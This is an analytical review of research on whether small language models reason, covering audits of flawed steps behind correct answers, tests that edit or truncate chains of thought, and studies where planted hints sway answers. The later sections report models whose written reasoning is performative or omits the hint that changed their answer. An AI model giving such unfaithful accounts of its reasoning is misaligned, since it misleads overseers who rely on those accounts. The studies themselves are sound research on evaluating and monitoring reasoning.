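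Molfese and colleagues sorted the errors into three types. The most common was a false or unverifiable claim about the world, which accounted for 42 to 62% of flawed traces, depending on the benchmark. For example, one model wrote that leaves are the primary source of nectar for honey. Invalid inferences accounted for 28 to 35%. In one case, a model described ecru as an almost white colour and then said it would not reflect much heat. The rest were misreadings of the question or the options. These shares cover all flawed traces, including those that ended in a wrong answer.

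The researchers also had OpenAI's o1-mini grade new answers from the same seven models. The table shows each model's average accuracy over the four benchmarks, first counting every correct answer and then only those whose steps o1-mini accepted.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and accepted steps | Share of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0% | 23.4% | 52% |
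| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.9% | 36.9% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.2% | 50.8% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.4% | 48.5% | 31% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.2% | 53.4% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0% | 67.5% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3% | 63.1% | 17% |

Within each family, larger models do better, and the human annotations show the same trend. The 1-billion-parameter model's correct answers were about three times as likely to fail the audit as the 8-billion model's, so models below 10 billion parameters differ too much to treat as one category.

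### Why the figures differ

Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies. Judges rejected 69% of its correct answers in Advani's and 17% in this one.

The threshold can't explain this, because Molfese and colleagues use a stricter one than Advani. They count a trace as flawed if any step is wrong. Their traces averaged seven or eight steps, and an eight-step trace with one wrong step has a Reasoning Integrity Score of 0.875, which Advani would pass.

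The tasks partly explain Advani's high rate of false steps. HotpotQA requires specific facts that a small model often lacks, so a high rate is plausible there, but it is much less plausible on GSM8K. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports human annotations of correct solutions from a mix of models, not only small ones. Of the GSM8K solutions, 3.5% (7 out of 200) contained a wrong step, compared with Advani's average of 55.4%. The share rose with difficulty, to 18.8% on the MATH benchmark and 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Correct answers with faulty working are therefore common in mathematics, but mainly on hard problems.

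That leaves the judges, and I would put most of the gap down to them.

Molfese and colleagues tested eight judges, which could see the correct answer, against their experts. GPT-4o-mini, which was on Advani's panel, accepted only about 55% of the traces that the experts had found entirely sound. Advani's majority vote would have corrected some of these false alarms, but only when both other judges accepted the trace. Even o1-mini, the best of the eight, rejected about 18% of sound traces. Its total rejection rate for the two largest models in the table is no higher than this, so many of those rejections could be false alarms. The 52% rejection rate for Llama-3.2-1B is too high for false alarms alone to explain.

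Small errors by a judge can also add up over a chain. If a panel wrongly rejected one sound step in ten, independently each time, it would mark 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of flawless four-step chains as flawed under Advani's rule. It would mark 8% of flawless five-step chains as flawed, because those fail only if the panel rejects at least two steps.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured error rate depends on the judge and on how the text is divided. The study used three language models to grade Qwen3-8B's written steps on medical exam questions. Kimi-K2.6 marked 30.6% of the steps as wrong, Hunyuan-A13B 18.2% and GLM-4-32B 9.7%, though the last two graded only a subset of the questions and gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. Cutting the text into longer chunks of sentences raised Kimi's figure for the first 500 questions from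 31% to 60%, because a longer chunk contains more claims that could be wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also had Kimi grade Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, and Kimi marked 6.7% of the steps as wrong. If the chains are of similar length, at most about a third of them can have more than a fifth of their steps wrong, because a fifth of the steps in a third of the chains is 6.7% of all steps. Together with the human annotations, this suggests that Advani's 55% is far too high an estimate of how often correct GSM8K answers follow a seriously flawed chain. It isn't a direct refutation, because Qwen3-8B is newer than Advani's three models.

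Another result supports the same conclusion. Advani trained a small classifier to predict the judges' verdicts from a numerical summary of the text's meaning and seven simple measures, such as the number of steps. The classifier scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such a summary seems unlikely to capture that a rate should have been 0.15 instead of 0.2, so the verdicts may partly reflect the topic and layout of a chain.

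### Better answers with worse steps

Judges are more trustworthy when they compare two models under the same conditions, because a judge's strictness affects both. To study distillation, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 worked solutions that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had written for US medical licensing exam questions. They then used judges to compare the steps Qwen3-8B wrote for 1,273 test questions before and after this training.

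After distillation, the student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% for single answers, and from 74.7% to 84.1% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. But the share of wrong steps in its reasoning also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, although the teacher's share was only 17.3%. Two clinical experts who graded 450 steps without knowing which model had written them each found a rise of about 13 percentage points in that share. In one case, both versions of the student chose the correct option, but the distilled one confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it.

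Wrong steps also became more common on questions that the student got right both before and after training, rising from 22.1% to 37.5%. So the common practice of training only on chains that end in a correct answer would not remove the problem.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions where the correct option had already been the student's second choice. These made up 123 of the 159 questions that distillation turned from wrong to right under the 64-answer vote. Distillation also turned 40 from right to wrong. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to favour the right option and to write like an expert, but didn't have the knowledge to get each medical claim right. The teacher had seen the correct answer before writing 4.3% of the training solutions, and these accounted for about a quarter of the rise in wrong steps.

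To test whether the distilled student was choosing an answer first and rationalising it afterwards, the researchers asked for the answer before the student had written any steps. The probability of the option it would eventually choose was 0.75 before distillation and 0.64 after. After distillation, the steps were less accurate, but the answer was also less settled in advance, which is another reason to assess the validity of the steps separately from the answer's reliance on them.

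The pattern did not carry over to mathematics. After a student model trained on GSM8K solutions, its share of wrong steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%, while its accuracy barely changed (92.4% to 92.6%). The teacher was a poor example to copy, since 8.8% of its own steps were wrong, compared with 6.7% of the student's before training. On ARC, accuracy rose by two points and the quality of the steps stayed about the same. In medicine, Mistral-7B was an exception. It started out much weaker and improved in both its answers and its steps.

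Jiang and colleagues conclude that student models risk giving better answers with worse steps when a short answer, such as an option letter, leaves most of a long explanation unchecked. This also happened in students with 14 and 32 billion parameters, both above the usual limit for small models, though their steps worsened less.

### A theorem prover as the judge

In formal logic problems, a program can check each claim exactly, so an audit doesn't have to rely on unreliable judges. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, this way. Each problem lists facts and rules about people, using made-up words for their properties. For example, Alice is "abcde", and if Alice is "abcde" then she is "bcdef". The model has to choose which of four statements follows. In the version they audited, the proof can be up to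 eight layers deep. The made-up words are new in every problem, so the model can't recall a stored answer.

The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model earned a reward only if its final answer was correct and in the required format, and nobody graded its steps. Its accuracy rose from 34% to 90%, compared with the 25% it would get by guessing.

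Wang and colleagues then gave it 500 new problems, four times each, and audited the 1,768 attempts (or rollouts) that ended in the right answer. A parser picked out each plain claim, such as "Alice is not bcdef", and skipped anything hypothetical. A theorem prover then checked whether the claim followed from the facts of the problem. Of some 89,000 claims, 94.6% did. In 89.4% of the attempts, the claims written before the final answer were enough to prove it. The true figure may be higher, because the check can miss proofs by elimination and proofs that skip a step.

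So a small model can write long, mostly valid chains of steps even when its training rewards only the answer. The researchers call this a "proof-faithfulness" audit, but it measures whether the written steps are valid, not whether the model used them.

How many of these attempts pass also depends heavily on the pass mark. Each contains about 50 claims, so an error rate of 5.4% means nearly three bad claims per attempt. If errors were independent, only about 6% of the attempts would have none, and the rule in *ReTraceQA* would count the rest as flawed. Nearly all would pass under Advani's cut-off. Checking whether the written claims support the answer seems better than either rule, because a stray mistake then doesn't count against an otherwise complete proof.

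Wang and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate perfect proofs. Its written steps contained even fewer errors, and they fully supported 97.7% of its correct answers. But its average score on eight other benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, fell from 49% to 24%, while the average for the model trained with rewards rose to 56%. Valid steps on one kind of problem are therefore weak evidence of a general ability to reason.

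Results are worse where a model can reach the answer by a shortcut. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with rewards for correct answers, this time on competition mathematics. The model had 1,024 attempts at each problem in a 2024 competition. It found the right answer at least once for about 58% of the problems, but found it with a sound solution for only 26.7%. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses could explain some of the difference.

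Mang and colleagues then trained the model by rewarding sound solutions, which they judged with a marking scheme written for each problem. The share of problems with at least one sound solution rose to 62.6%. The model was no larger than before, so its size can't have been the only cause of the faulty solutions.

### From flawed steps to no reasoning

Whether these audits show that small models don't reason depends first on what the flaws are. Mang and colleagues had four annotators sort the flaws in their model's correct solutions into six very different categories.

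| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a rule | 21 |
| Miracle step | The correct expression appears with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Treating a triangle as equilateral, which happens to be the right case | 18 |
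| Harmless error | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of *x* | 15 |

More than half of these faults (the unchecked conditions, hasty generalisations and unproved assumptions) are gaps in rigour. A student would lose marks for them in an exam but would still have reasoned. Similarly, many of the errors in *ReTraceQA* are false beliefs about the world, and people can reason well from false beliefs. The miracle steps are the best evidence that some answers didn't come from the written steps. When the model had to answer without any steps, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely ones for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults.

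Guessing is another explanation, and a good one for the smallest models. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right half the time however bad its steps are, which may be why StrategyQA has the highest share of flawed chains. Llama-3.2-1B got only 53.7% of those questions right, and o1-mini accepted the steps in well under half of its correct answers. Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025), in *Stands to Reason*, found something similar when they scored models by hand on whether a phrase was an idiom or literal. They attributed most of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers to chance. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning was close in quality to that of much larger models when its answer was right, and much worse when its answer was wrong. It is reasonable to conclude that the smallest models did little reasoning on these tasks, but the same evidence counts against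 that conclusion for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Larger models also give correct answers with faulty working. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every correct answer they had checked from their small model had unsound working. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, but 4 of those solutions were faulty. o4-mini answered 25 correctly, but 12 of those solutions were faulty. If faulty working proves that a model doesn't reason, then these larger models didn't reason on the questions where their solutions were faulty.

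People also write down wrong steps and still get the right answer. A shopkeeper working out 15% of 80 might write 0.2 but multiply by 0.15 in her head and charge the right amount. We would say that she reasoned correctly but made a mistake in writing it down. If a model can do the same, a wrong written step is weak evidence about how it computed the answer.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a single wrong step as decisive. It also fits models that write long chains of steps and explore several approaches. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces how the steps in such chains connect, and reports that 79.6% of wrong steps never feed into the final answer, often because the model abandons that approach. Another 6.0% feed into a correct answer. Only this second group resembles the shopkeeper's slip, because in the first the model visibly drops the error.

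But the reply works only if slips are fairly rare. If the shopkeeper wrote the wrong rate more than half the time, we would wonder how she was getting her answers. The human annotations of GSM8K are consistent with occasional slips, but Advani's figures, if they were right, would not be.

We can also learn more about the shopkeeper by asking her to explain the sum again or giving her a different one. A model that corrects a slip without writing the correction has to do so inside the network, where the number of sequential operations per token is limited. That is plausible for 15% of 80, but less so for an eight-step problem, unless the other written steps do most of the calculation. We could test the short sums by trying many unfamiliar numbers. If a model kept writing 0.2 but still calculated 15% correctly, that would be evidence that it was doing the calculation internally.

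## Changing a written step to see whether the answer follows

To find out whether a model used a written step, researchers change the step and check whether the answer changes. These experiments follow the design of *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). That study mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter model from the AI company Anthropic, but other researchers have since run similar tests on small models.

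In one of their questions, 30% of the imaginary Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. It wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and chose the option 7.2%.

In the simplest test, the researchers showed the model none of its own chain of thought, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences did not change it.

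In the second test, another language model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. When the 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. So its answer relied on the altered step, but the test could easily have missed this. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the option closest to its result, yet 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked 7.2%, it would have seemed to ignore a step that it had used.

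The table shows how much the answers depended on the chain in five of the eight tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer never changed, wherever the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
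| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC, harder questions | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC, easier questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended most on its written steps on the tasks where it was least accurate without them. But on LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer while raising accuracy by only one point.

Two further tests checked for hidden ways a chain might help. Rewording the chain made almost no difference to accuracy, so the model was probably not storing useful information in its exact wording. Replacing the chain with dots made the model no more accurate than having no chain, although researchers have since trained models to make use of meaningless steps.

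### Why larger models seemed to rely on their steps less

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a test that took less compute. They asked each question with and without written steps and counted how often the answer changed. Their models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than models of every other size on six. They also tested addition, where answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was shorter.

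The researchers' explanation was that a large model can often answer straight away, so its steps make no difference. The models below 13 billion parameters also kept their answers more often, but the researchers suspected that this was because these models could not yet use the steps, which hardly improved their accuracy. On this evidence, the small models' answers mostly did not depend on the steps they wrote.

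Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with open models and found a simpler explanation, which is that some small models prefer a particular letter. Their slides show the question about televisions with its options in two orders. The model answers D both times, although D is 7.2% in one order and 4.67% in the other. A model that always answers D will give the same answer with and without steps, whatever the steps contain.

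The 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of small open models, is an extreme case. Without written steps, it scored 100% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because the correct option in the original file is always A. When the researchers shuffled the options, its score fell to 26%.

To correct for such habits, Bentham and colleagues divide one rate by another:

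normalised score = *U* / *N*

*U* is the share of questions on which the model gives the same letter with and without steps. *N* is the share on which, without steps, it gives the same letter before and after the options are randomly reordered.

Suppose there are four options. A model that always answers D has *U* = 1 and *N* = 1, so it scores 1. A model that always finds the right answer, with or without steps, also has *U* = 1, but the right answer keeps its letter in only a quarter of the shuffles, so *N* = ¼ and the model scores 4. A model that guesses at random has *U* = ¼ and *N* = ¼, so it scores 1. The first two models looked equally unfaithful under the original measure, but the correction gives the one that always answers D the same score as the guesser.

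Another way to remove the bias is to order the options differently in the prompts with and without steps, then check whether the model picks the same option rather than the same letter. The table shows how this changes the results on the harder ARC questions, with results from the different-order test in the last column.

| Model | Same answer, same order | Same answer, different orders | Accuracy with steps |
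|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 99.8% | 23.0% | 26.2% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 84.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 32.2% | 22.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 65.1% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 68.6% | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 76.8% | 75.2% | 77.0% |

With different orders, the Pythia models gave the same answer twice about as often as two random guesses would match. This removes the evidence that they ignored their steps, but it doesn't suggest that they used them, because their accuracy was also no better than chance and a model that guesses twice will usually give two different answers.

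The last two columns of the table are almost the same, and this pattern holds across the tasks. Differences in accuracy account for 74% of the variation in the normalised score and 86% in the version with different orders, compared with under 3% for the original measure. Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. On the easier ARC questions, the largest Llama 2 model was right about 92% of the time without steps and 91% with them. Its error rates of 8% and 9% add up to 17%, so its two answers had to agree on at least 83% of the questions. A capable model facing easy questions will therefore look unfaithful by this measure, whether or not it uses its steps.

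A person who can work out 15% of 80 mentally may still do it on paper and use what they wrote. Changing a number on the paper might reveal this, but asking them for the answer with and without paper would not.

### Four boxes and a list of swaps

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) changes a written step in a task where every step has exactly one right answer. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D. The model reads a list of swaps, writes the contents of all the boxes after each swap, and then gives the final arrangement. In the edited version, the prompt contains the start of a solution with one arrangement changed, and the model continues from there.

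| | Correct steps | With step 1 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Step 1: swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | C B A D |
| Step 2: swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | C A B D |

If the model ends at C A B D, its answer followed the edit. If it ends at B C A D, it repaired the error. Any other arrangement means it lost track. The wrong step leads to a specific wrong answer that a model would rarely reach by chance, whereas on multiple-choice questions an answer can stay the same by accident.

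Xin tested 25 open models on 1,800 problems, each with 2 to 24 swaps. The 25 include some models at several stages of training and a compressed copy of one. The table gives results for the versions trained to follow instructions. The last model in the table is larger than the usual limit for small models.

| Model | Steps correct up to the point of the edit | Answer follows the edit | Correct after 24 swaps, no edit |
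|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85% | 73% | 42% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 40% | 27% | 4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 94% | 85% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 23% | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 93% | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 96% | 91% | 85% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 89% | 94% | 69% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The first column of figures comes from runs without an edit. In the Qwen3 versions without instruction training, the share of answers that followed the edit rose from 16% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97% at 14 billion. At 4 billion parameters and above, instruction training changed this share by at most 3 percentage points. Lanham and colleagues had wondered whether instruction-trained models might be less influenced by their own text, but these results show little sign of that.

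Xin describes the rise in Qwen3 with an S-shaped curve. With *N* for the number of parameters, the share of answers that follow the edit is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(log₁₀ *N* − *b*)))

where *a* sets how steep the curve is and *b* where its midpoint falls. The fitted midpoint, where half of the answers follow the edit, is at about 1.07 billion parameters. But this is a curve through ten models from one family, and it doesn't carry over well to the others. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters followed the edit less often than Qwen3 with 1.7 billion.

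A model's skill at the task predicts the result much better than its size does. Across the 25 models, the correlation between getting the steps right and following the edit was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Bentham and colleagues had found that the measure was similarly linked to accuracy and took this as a reason to distrust it. The link here could have an equally mundane cause, because a model that can't carry out swaps can't work forward from an altered arrangement either.

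Xin tries to address this by using only problems where the model's unedited steps were correct up to the point of the edit. On these problems, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models followed the edit 39 to 44% of the time, more than twice the overall rate. Among the 12 models whose steps before the edit were correct on at least half of the problems, larger models still tended to follow the edit more often (a rank correlation of 0.80). Xin concludes that smaller models rely less than larger ones on what they have written, including on problems where they wrote it correctly.

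That conclusion doesn't quite follow. The control checks the steps before the edit, but a model must also get every later step right to reach the expected answer. Llama 3.1 answered 42% of the 24-swap problems correctly. If its errors are independent, it gets about 96.5% of individual steps right, since 0.965²⁴ is about 0.42. With ten steps left after the edit, it would reach the expected answer only about 70% of the time, even if it relied completely on the altered step.

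The wrong answers also suggest that the smallest models lose track of the arrangement rather than ignore the text. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters and no instruction training followed the edit 16% of the time, repaired it 4% of the time, and gave some other arrangement 77% of the time. There are 24 possible arrangements, so random guessing would also produce the right one about 4% of the time. No model repaired more than 6% of the edits. Final answers almost never contradicted the last step the model had written.

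### What the models could not have stored or done silently

With 24 swaps, there are 24 possible starting arrangements and six pairs of boxes to choose from at each step, which makes 24 × 6²⁴, or about 10²⁰, problems. Storing an answer to each would take about 5 × 10²⁰ bits, about 20 billion times the capacity estimated earlier for a model with 7 billion parameters. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters got 85% of these problems right, so it can't have been recalling the answers.

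The model could have stored the individual steps, since there are only 24 × 6 = 144 combinations of an arrangement and a swap, and a table that small would fit in any of these models. But combining stored steps in the right order is still a procedure, as it is in column addition. An accuracy of 85% after 24 swaps implies that the model gets about 99.3% of the steps right.

With four or more swaps, the models also needed to write the steps down. When Xin asked for only the final arrangement, the models that could otherwise do the task were right 4.1% of the time on average, close to the 4.2% expected by chance. With two swaps, some models could answer without writing the steps, and the success rate of the instruction-trained Qwen3 models rose from 9% for the smallest to 58% for the largest.

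This is good evidence that some small models reason in Kempt and Lavie's sense. These models build on their own text to reach answers they can't reach without it. The evidence is less complete under Nwadike and colleagues' definition, because the model can read what to do next and when to stop from the list of swaps. The task also doesn't test whether the procedure works on other subject matter, because the boxes always contain the same four letters.

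Xin also notes that even when the answer follows the edit, the network may be doing other computation in parallel. Editing the chain can't reveal influences on the answer that the chain never mentions, such as a hint in the question.

### Answers that are settled before the chain ends

Another experiment appears to give the opposite result about size. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a chain at which a model settles on its answer. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations up to a given point in the chain. They also gave the text up to that point to a second language model and asked it which option the first model seemed to be choosing, or whether it was too early to tell. They call a chain "performative" if the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can.

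In one case, DeepSeek-R1, a very large model (671 billion parameters), had to explain the term "New World Order". From the first step, the probe gave option B a probability of over 90%. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the accuracy of the probe, based on the activations, and that of the reader, based on the text, rose over the course of the chain. The difference depended heavily on how hard the questions were. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU, where many questions only require recall, and 0.012 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the two accuracies rose at about the same rate.

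The researchers then tested four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on MMLU. The gap between probe and reader was narrower in the smaller models, especially in the first half of the chain. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the same question is harder for a smaller model, so it has to work out more of the answer as it writes.

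I give this less weight than the results for DeepSeek-R1 itself. The gap also narrows if the probe is inaccurate, and the probes got worse as the models got smaller, averaging 88% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, 64% for the 7-billion one and 55% for the 1.5-billion one. This may be because the smaller models had not yet settled on an answer, or because the probes missed an answer that was there. Even in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe did better than the reader. The researchers left GPQA out of this comparison because it was too hard for the smaller models.

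### How difficulty affects reliance

Lanham and colleagues found that the largest models needed their steps least, and the MMLU results are consistent with this. But Xin found that larger models followed their steps more. Xin attributes the difference to how hard the task is for the particular model.

Written steps should matter most when a model can do a task only with them, and less when the task is too hard even with steps or possible without them. As models grow, a task that was too hard becomes possible with steps, and may later become possible without them. No model up to 14 billion parameters can solve the box problems with four or more swaps without steps, but the larger ones can solve them with steps, so they depend more on what they write. A large model, unlike a small one, can already answer many MMLU questions without steps. This would also explain why answers in the 2023 study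 changed most often at 13 billion parameters and less often in smaller and larger models.

So it makes little sense to ask whether small models rely on their steps without saying on which problems.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Xin expects models to start ignoring the written steps on short problems as they learn to solve them without writing steps. The largest Qwen3 model already gets 58% of the two-swap problems right without steps, but with instruction training it followed the edit in all but about 7 of the 1,800 problems. Even if all 7 were two-swap problems, it would have followed the edit in over 97% of the 300 problems of that length, so it often followed a written step it didn't need.

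A model can follow steps it doesn't need, so changing a step may change its answer even if it could answer correctly without any steps. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern in several languages. Removing the end of a chain harmed the answers less than putting a wrong value there, which the models often copied. The larger models depended less on the end of the chain, either because they reasoned better internally or because they had memorised the answers.

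### Following a step without checking it

There was good reason to distrust the altered step in Xin's study, because a single comparison with the line above would have exposed the error. In the example, swapping boxes 1 and 2 of A B C D cannot give C B A D, since C should still be in box 3.

A model could recover by redoing one swap from the last correct line, since the steps before the edit are still correct and still in the text. Xin says instead that a model could recover only by silently redoing every swap from the start. The models almost never redid that one swap. The strict format may be part of the reason, since three worked examples in the prompt showed the model exactly how to write each line and left no place for a remark such as "wait, that's wrong".

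In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, kept the first few steps, and asked 13 models to write the rest. In some solutions they changed the result of one calculation, and in others they left steps out. Each figure in the table is a percentage of 100 problems.

| Model | Correct opening | One wrong result | Before removing steps | After removing steps |
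|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, 3 billion | 80% | 22% | 78% | 63% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 95% | 39% | 91% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96% | 61% | 92% | 89% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 98% | 69% | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 99% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Gemma's score didn't drop when steps were missing, but it fell 56 points when one was wrong. The model could work out missing steps from the question, but it rarely used the question to check a number already written in the steps.

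In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives half of them away. The researchers changed the step 42 + 14 = 56 to 42 + 14 = 54. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose size is not public, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the solution given to Google's Gemini 3 Flash contained a similar error, 40 − 7 = 89. The model called this a typo, used 33 and got the right answer.

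These results seem to conflict with Xin's, because here the larger models followed the errors less. According to Xin, a wrong sum contradicts information in the question, so a capable model can recompute it. The range of sizes probably matters too, since most of the models that lost only a few points were far larger than 14 billion parameters, the top of Xin's range. Two small models appear in both studies. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters followed 85% of the altered box arrangements and lost 59% of its correct answers when given wrong sums. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, the figures were 73% and 36%. When solving ordinary word problems, both models made more use of information they could check.

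Following a wrong step is evidence that the step helped to produce the answer, but not that the model used good judgement. A clerk who continues from a colleague's subtotal without checking it is still doing arithmetic, and will get the right total whenever the subtotal is right, but hasn't considered whether the subtotal follows from the figures above it. The Taking Condition requires something like that consideration, and a model that continues from 42 + 14 = 54 shows no sign of meeting it.

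Small models usually used the correct number when it appeared alongside a wrong one. Aravindan and Kejriwal also left the correct calculation in place and added a line attributing an absurd result, such as ¾ × 4000 = −8528, to the problem's author. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 17 points, but Gemma lost only 7 and the larger Ministral lost only 2.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models complete, correct working followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%.

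Garcia argues that this distorts many tests of reliance. When the last third of a GSM8K solution contained errors, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the line that states the answer, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the original drop therefore came from copying the stated answer rather than from errors in the calculations. Xin's test avoids this problem because at least one more swap always comes between the altered step and the answer.

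Small models can still use the earlier steps when they aren't given the answer. On problems that Garcia wrote so that the last steps didn't contain the answer, errors in the opening steps lowered scores by 77 points. When the models wrote their own solutions, they settled on an answer early less than 5% of the time.

Garcia's results also make it more likely that the final answer in the 15% example just repeats the 12 from the line above.

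## Hints that go unmentioned, in models and in people

Researchers plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it, to look for influences that editing the chain would miss. The test has three steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint added, for instance a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to C, read the new chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor.

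A chain that doesn't mention the professor can't be a full account of how the model got to C, because the professor was the only thing that changed. This assumes that the model would have repeated its first answer without the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, using larger models, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave the models worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models' answers shifted towards A, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried the test on models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

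### Whether small models disclose less

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. With the five hints that added text to the prompt, 10,276 answers changed to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

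Several of the models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both counts, in billions.

| Model | Maker | All parameters | Used per token | Hint given as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 685 | 37 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 | 37 | 75% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 230 | 10 | 73% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 196 | 11 | 75% |
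| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 117 | 5.1 | 85% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | AI2 | 32 | 32 | 81% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 32 | 32 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 27 | 27 | 68% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 21 | 3 | 63% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | NVIDIA | 9 | 9 | 61% |
| OLMo-3-7B | AI2 | 7 | 7 | 57% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | not public | not public | 40% |

Young concludes that training and model family predict disclosure better than size does. The main evidence is that the number of parameters used per token accounts for only 7% of the variation in disclosure rates. But Young did no matching calculation for training or family, and instead compared pairs of models. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B are the same size but 25 points apart, which supports the claim about training. The two DeepSeek models are 15 points apart, which suggests that training matters but also that family doesn't fully determine the rate.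 The two OLMo models are 24 points apart, and the larger one discloses more.

The result for size also depends on which parameters we count. Small models are usually defined by their total parameters. If we repeat Young's calculation with total parameters for the eleven models whose sizes are public, size accounts for about 55% of the variation. Eleven models are too few to establish a rule, and the larger ones may have had better training, but these data don't show that size is unimportant. The two models below 10 billion parameters came ninth and tenth out of twelve, although the hints swayed them less often than they swayed most of the others.

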